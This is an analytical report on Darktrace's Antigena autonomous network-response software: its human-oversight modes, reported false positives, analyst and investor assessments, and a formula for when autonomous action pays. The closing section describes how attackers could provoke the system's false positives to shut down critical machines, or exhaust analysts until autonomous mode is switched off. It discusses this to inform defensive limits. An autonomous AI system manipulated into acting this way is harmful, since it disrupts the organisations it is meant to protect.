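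Darktrace has mostly answered by explaining the software's decisions. Poppy Gustafsson told Computer Weekly's *Darktrace CEO Poppy Gustafsson on her AI Safety Summit goals* (2023) that the company hired a games designer early on to show users visually what the technology was doing and why. Nicole Carignan, another Darktrace executive, goes further in TechNadu's *Why Security Teams Should Expect Failure Before They Expect Prevention*, saying that analysts should see the evidence, the system's confidence level and what an action might disrupt. Knowing the likely disruption is especially useful because it gives a busy analyst a reason to slow down for proposals that could do real harm.

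### Failsafes and current practice

Gustafsson also wanted "a human failsafe mode", in which a person could take control from an AI if the worst happened. She was talking about AI in general, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. A failsafe is compatible with active mode, since it doesn't require anyone to approve actions in advance. But she also warned against people handing all their problems to AI and losing "our skills". Eagan's account doesn't address this risk. If Antigena handles every urgent incident, the analysts who are supposed to oversee it get less practice at handling one themselves, and they will need that practice most when it fails.

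Recent advice mostly favours automation with people at the riskiest points. A white paper by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy KPMG, summarised in Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum report highlights growing role of AI in cybersecurity operations*, recommends structured pilots, continuous monitoring and human judgement. It lists over-reliance on automation among the risks of systems that act with little human involvement. In Perception, a security system that Microsoft released in November 2026, AI agents investigate and act within boundaries that people have approved. According to Darktrace's *Microsoft Perception, Agentic Insiders and the Role of Behavioral Security* (2026), security teams still approve the high-impact actions. Darktrace endorses a similar rule for response in general, with immediate action when confidence is high and a person involved "when it matters".

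That is a more careful position than Eagan's in 2019, because the need for approval depends on the action and doesn't disappear once the customer trusts the software. But Darktrace isn't entirely consistent. Its *Security after signatures* lists "waiting for confirmation before acting" among the habits that leave defenders behind.

There seems to be no public figure for how many customers use active mode. Eagan mentioned nearly 2,500 companies when discussing trust-building in 2019, but that was Darktrace's whole customer base. Darktrace's *AGM Statement* (2021) reports more than 5,900 customers, 86% of whom had at least two products. A company can buy Antigena and never let it act alone, so sales figures don't show how many use active mode. Mike Beck, Darktrace's chief information security officer, told Investment Reports (2025) that customers had gone from disbelief to expecting AI to act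 by itself. He compared the product to a dial that customers turn up as their trust grows, but gave no numbers. At least one customer still limited the product's autonomy in December 2025, when the GhostSocks malware reached its network.

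## How practitioners and analysts judged the reliability and risks

Darktrace promised in a 2018 white paper that Antigena's autonomous response acts only on threats it is highly confident about and doesn't disrupt the business. These are separate claims, because a product could be wrong quite often but do too little each time for anyone to mind, or be wrong once a year and take down a hospital's admissions system. Customers, analysts and investors have said a lot about how well Antigena works, but they have rarely separated the two claims.

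### Fifty blocks a day

In May 2018, a year after WannaCry, Darktrace announced that Antigena was defending more than 200 organisations and blocking seven threats a minute. In the announcement, carried by Cambridge Network, Darktrace also said Antigena saved each security analyst an average of ten hours a week. Seven blocks a minute is 10,080 a day, or about 50 for each organisation. The announcement doesn't give the number of wrong blocks, but if 1% were wrong, the average customer would have had one about every two days.

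Darktrace didn't define a threat either. Fifty threats a day is about 18,000 a year, and an ordinary company is unlikely to face that many serious attacks. Antigena may have blocked the same device several times, and some blocks may have enforced rules against things like Tor. If those don't explain the number, Antigena was acting on fairly weak suspicions. That could still be sensible if each action did little harm, but "high-confidence" suggests stronger evidence.

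The error rate would have been easy to estimate, because the average customer had 300 actions in six days, enough to test for a rate of 1%. Somebody would have had to check each action, but a company with 200 customers could have checked a sample.

BTW Media, a technology trade site, collected several later figures from Darktrace's customer stories, and they have the same gap. At NCG, a British education group, the software resolved 97% of potential incidents in one month by itself. At Vulcan Steel, it reduced 2.2 billion events over three months to 27 incidents for people to investigate, which is a good result only if it was right to exclude the rest. BTW Media points out that the stories omit the original false-positive rate and the number of decisions that the customer reversed.

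At Vulcan Steel, autonomous responses took an average of 30.5 seconds, about 15 times as long as the two seconds Darktrace advertised in 2018. The two times may be measured from different starting points. If Vulcan Steel's is measured from the first sign of trouble, an average response would come just too late to stop the fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's data, who broke out in 27 seconds.

### Praise from customers and analysts

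The 2018 announcement quotes three customers, none of whom described an attack that Antigena had stopped. Craig York of Milton Keynes NHS Trust, which chose Darktrace after WannaCry, was confident that the trust would be better placed to fend off another serious attack. Tom Johnson of Penn Highlands Healthcare reported the discovery of a dozen malware infections that his organisation hadn't known about, but that is a success for detection, not autonomous response. Richard Jenkins of the International Baccalaureate said the software identified threats faster and more precisely than any human could.

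Christopher Mangava, who administers cyber-security at the mining company Tharisa, told PeerSpot's *Darktrace* (2026), a collection of user reviews, that the autonomous mode was particularly valuable. In his example, if a device pulls more than 2.5 gigabytes of data within a few minutes, Antigena blocks it for an hour and raises an alert. If the behaviour continues, Antigena keeps extending the block until the device is fully isolated. A support engineer quoted in G2's *Darktrace / NETWORK Reviews* called automatic blocking "a big win" and said it was usually right.

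Users' overall ratings are high. The product averages 4.4 out of 5 across 46 reviews on G2, and Darktrace (2025) reports a rating of 4.8 from 242 reviews on Gartner Peer Insights, a review site run by the research firm Gartner. People who write reviews aren't a random sample of customers, but these reviewers had experience using the product.

Darktrace's white paper also quotes one-line endorsements from the research firms 451 Research, IDC, Ovum and Forrester. 451 Research said Antigena acts faster than any security practitioner could. IDC said it lets organisations fight back "without disrupting daily activities", which is the promise that matters most here. But Darktrace gives no titles or dates for the analysts' reports, so a reader can't tell whether IDC had measured disruption or was describing the product's purpose. Heinemeyer quotes Lawrence Pingree, a Gartner analyst, who called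 autonomous decisions the next phase in security, but this is a prediction about the industry and doesn't mention Antigena.

Gartner's later assessment of Darktrace is fuller and more mixed. Its Magic Quadrant sorts companies in a market into Leaders, Challengers, Visionaries and Niche Players. In *Magic Quadrant for Network Detection and Response*, Lintemuth and ElTahawy (2025) rated Darktrace a Leader among companies whose products watch network traffic for abnormal behaviour. They praised its interface, large library of detection models and ability to work without a cloud connection. But they warned that the product needs tuning during and after installation to reduce false positives, and that customers find it complex to manage. They didn't warn about false positives for Corelight or ExtraHop, two of the other Leaders. They also noted that Darktrace's contracts outside the European Union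 don't include a service-level agreement, which makes it harder for customers to hold the company to account.

Lintemuth and ElTahawy list a low false-positive rate after initial tuning as an optional feature, and link it to making a product trustworthy enough for automated response. But a product must automate responses, directly or through other tools, to belong in this market, according to Spotlight's *Magic Quadrant for Network Detection and Response* (2026), a summary of the following year's report. Eagan's idea has therefore become a standard feature without the accuracy it depends on becoming one too.

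Darktrace was a Leader again in 2026, alongside ExtraHop and Vectra AI. Spotlight explains that the label recognises momentum in sales and mind share as well as a record of delivering well-integrated products. The label is a reasonable guide to which companies a buyer should consider, but a poor one to how often Antigena blocks the wrong thing.

Forrester's latest evaluation of similar products (2025) covered 12 vendors, including Darktrace, but only Forrester's clients can see the full scores. Forrester noted that most of these products only observe traffic and have no built-in way to respond, which makes Darktrace unusual. It also assessed how clearly each vendor explains its detections to analysts who aren't network experts.

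### What users complain about

Most complaints about false positives concern false alerts, which waste an analyst's time. A wrong autonomous action is more serious because it interrupts other people's work, but reviewers don't always say which kind of error they mean.

One reviewer who works in manufacturing gave the product five stars on G2 and liked that it "cuts us off the moment something goes wrong", but added that, very rarely, a false positive means IT has to bring the team back online. Another user, in G2's *Darktrace / NETWORK*, wrote that Antigena sometimes throws false positives. These are the clearest reports of Antigena disrupting the business despite the promise that it would not. Neither customer seems to have considered the disruption a reason to stop using it.

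The support engineer who praised automatic blocking identified changing IP addresses as a possible cause. These numbers identify computers to other machines on a network, and they often change. When they do, he wrote, Darktrace sometimes ties a device to the wrong activity. An automatic response could then restrict the wrong machine even if the software had judged the suspicious behaviour correctly.

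Harmless work can also look like theft. Pasan Jayarathna, a network security engineer, told PeerSpot about a developer who was copying files from inside the company to a cloud service. Darktrace raised an alert because he had never done this before. The team asked him about it and learned that he was setting up a new application. Jayarathna described this as a success, and the alert was useful, since somebody should probably ask about a large unexplained transfer. But under a rule like the one Mangava described, the developer might have lost his connection for an hour, and for longer if he kept trying.

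Users disagree about how long the software takes to start working well. One consultant on PeerSpot said a week or two, while Peter Murphy of Pobl Group said it took three to six months to become fully effective. A security officer on G2 wrote that his team spent the first few months tuning and validating alerts. He also found some decisions opaque and worried about having to explain a "black box" to executives and compliance staff. In TrustRadius' *Darktrace Threat Identification and Analysis* (2025), a reviewer who gave the product 8 out of 10 said it had so many settings that it was hard to tune. Another customer there dealt with the early false positives by running it in manual mode until the team was comfortable.

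Darktrace also seems to have problems with email. A security team leader at Al Tuwairqi Group, which used it to catch phishing, reported "a high ratio of false positive information" on PeerSpot. His company was a Darktrace partner, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Antigena can also fail to act at all. Malebo Lethoba, a security analyst at a large healthcare company, told PeerSpot that autonomous response didn't work in a shared data centre. Antigena's connection resets go through the customer's central network switch, and a company renting space in someone else's data centre may not control that switch, so it could pay for autonomous response and still be unprotected.

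### Doubts from investors

In October 2021 the London stockbroker Peel Hunt told clients that Darktrace was worth about half its market price, and the shares fell by roughly a quarter. Much of Peel Hunt's reasoning was financial, but its analysts had also spoken to customers. The Stack reported that many of these customers thought the product was "more of a glorified rule/pattern-based system", and Verdict reported that many saw a gap between the promise and the reality. Neither outlet says how many customers the analysts spoke to. Bloomberg's *Darktrace Plunges After Peel Hunt Forecasts 50% Downside* reports that some of the experts Peel Hunt consulted called the product a gimmick, while others felt it offered protection in a serious attack.

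Darktrace replied that Peel Hunt had looked only at its network business and that its customers were highly satisfied. Joel Stradling, a research director at IDC, thought that Darktrace had been very innovative when it started but that competitors had since caught up.

The criticism that Antigena is a glorified set of rules is more about marketing than reliability, since a simple rule can still stop ransomware. But it does weaken Eagan's claim that only AI could do so.

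A harsher attack came from Quintessential Capital Management, a short seller that stood to profit if Darktrace's share price fell. Its report *Autonomy 2.0?* (2023) is mostly about Darktrace's accounting, but a short passage near the end covers the product. Most of the people the fund interviewed were sceptical, complaining that the software missed both real and test attacks and produced many false positives even after the learning period. The fund doesn't say how many people it interviewed. It conceded that Darktrace had a real product with legitimate sales and that a few interviewees thought well of the product.

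Darktrace (2023) replied on the day of publication that Quintessential had never contacted it. In a longer statement the next day, Darktrace defended its accounts in detail but said only that its technology was "world-class", without addressing false positives or missed attacks. Quintessential's description of the product is weak evidence by itself, but its complaint about false positives fits what Gartner's analysts and several satisfied customers reported.

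### The missing error rate

None of these customers, analysts or investors gives an independently measured rate of wrong actions. The closest thing to an outside test is an experiment by a G2 reviewer who worked in financial services. The reviewer scanned their company's network using UDP, a common method of sending data between computers. Darktrace didn't detect the scan, though the reviewer had made no effort to hide it. When the reviewer asked about it, Darktrace built a custom model to watch UDP traffic. This was only one test, and it showed a missed attack rather than a false positive.

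Measuring properly how often Antigena acts wrongly would be difficult. The Stack advised people buying protection for individual computers to start with tests by MITRE Engenuity, a non-profit that has imitated the methods of known criminal groups. Such tests are a good way to find out which attacks a product catches. To count Antigena's mistakes, a tester would also need weeks of ordinary office traffic, including strange but harmless events, because Antigena learns what is normal on site. If networks differ as much as Eagan said, the result might not apply to another company.

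BTW Media suggests that each buyer run a trial and agree in advance on what to count, including wrong containments, reversed responses and interruptions to the business. These trials would be useful to buyers, but the public would learn from them only if buyers published the results.

There also seems to be no well-documented public case of Antigena causing a major outage, which is mildly reassuring after a decade of use. But companies have good reason to keep such outages quiet, and brief disconnections like those the G2 reviewer reported would not make the news.

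### How sure does the software need to be?

Even a very low false-positive rate can produce mostly wrong actions, because nearly all devices are healthy at any given moment. Suppose attackers have compromised 2 of a company's 10,000 devices. The software catches both but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the healthy devices, about 10. It therefore acts about 12 times and is right twice, or about 17% of the time.

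That sounds terrible, but whether it matters depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged device is really under attack, *C* the cost of acting wrongly and *L* the loss that acting prevents. Acting gains *L* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it pays on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranged, this gives:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

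The table applies the formula to three actions, again with invented costs. The last column covers the case where all 12 actions are of the same kind, with 2 right and 10 wrong.

| Action | Cost of a mistake (*C*) | Loss prevented (*L*) | Acting pays above | Result of 12 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | £500 | £500,000 | 0.1% | £995,000 gained |
| Isolate a hospital system | £200,000 | £500,000 | 29% | £1,000,000 lost |
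| Block one of the hospital system's connections | £5,000 | £250,000 | 2% | £450,000 gained |

Software that is wrong five times out of six is still well worth using on laptops, but it would do far more harm than good if it shut down hospital systems. To break even there, it would have to cut its false positives from 10 to 5.

The third row shows why Darktrace emphasized narrow actions so heavily. Blocking one connection may stop only part of an attack, so the example halves the loss prevented. But a mistake also costs far less, so the action is worth taking even at fairly low confidence. Reversibility also limits the cost of a mistake, which stops growing once someone undoes the action. If Antigena's mistakes really do cost little, 50 blocks a day on modest evidence could be reasonable. Darktrace's promise not to disrupt the business would then matter more than its promise of high confidence.

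The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but if someone can respond within 15 minutes, *L* is only the damage the attack would do in that time. A slow intruder might do £10,000 of damage, and the software would then need to be 95% sure before isolating the hospital system. It makes sense to leave that decision to a person if one is available.

Mistakes could cost more than the example suggests. False positives tend to arrive together, since a merger or a move to a new cloud service can make hundreds of devices look strange on the same morning. Isolating one laptop costs £500, but isolating every laptop in the finance department on payday costs much more than £500 each. Repeated mistakes also reduce analysts' trust in the system. BTW Media warns that analysts who see it overreact whenever the business changes will turn its response settings down, making it less effective against a real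 attack.

In *Confidence Is Not Permission* (2026), an episode of the KBKast podcast, Sean Duca said that a system should pass two separate checks before it acts: whether its confidence is high enough, and whether the business allows it to touch that machine. The system might isolate a workstation by itself, but a person would always be brought in for a domain controller, the server that manages logins for a whole network. Duca's company, getsoteria.ai, sells autonomous security software, so he has an interest in the argument.

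Duca's fixed limit is too strict by the formula, since isolating even a domain controller is worthwhile once confidence is high enough. But the formula works only if *p* is an accurate probability, and a threat score isn't necessarily one. Darktrace has published nothing to show that Antigena's score reliably corresponds to the chance of an attack. If it doesn't, Duca's limit is the safer rule for the few machines that a company can't do without.

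### Provoking the defence

An attacker could also cause false positives on purpose. This follows from how Antigena works, though nobody seems to have reported such an attack. An intruder might be able to shut down a hospital's booking system without encrypting it. Tricking the system into contacting unfamiliar servers, for example, might be odd enough behaviour for Antigena to cut it off.

An attacker would choose the machine where a wrong action would do the most harm, so an average error rate would not predict the damage. Because earlier anomalies stay in a device's threat score, an attacker who kept provoking Antigena could also make it go from blocking one connection to imposing much broader restrictions. The extending blocks Mangava described have the same weakness.

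An intruder could also set off false alarms deliberately. A week of pointless disconnections might persuade a tired team to switch active mode off just before the real attack. Human confirmation mode wouldn't necessarily help, because the attacker could hide the one proposal that mattered among hundreds of others. Duca makes a similar point about attackers overwhelming human approvers.

Sensible limits would contain much of the damage. A company could make blocks expire unless a person renews them, cap the number of devices that Antigena may restrict at once, and exempt its most important servers from anything harsher than a blocked connection. Each limit also helps a real attacker a little. Ransomware that infects 500 machines would exceed a cap of 50, and an intruder who discovered which servers were exempt would know which ones to attack first.
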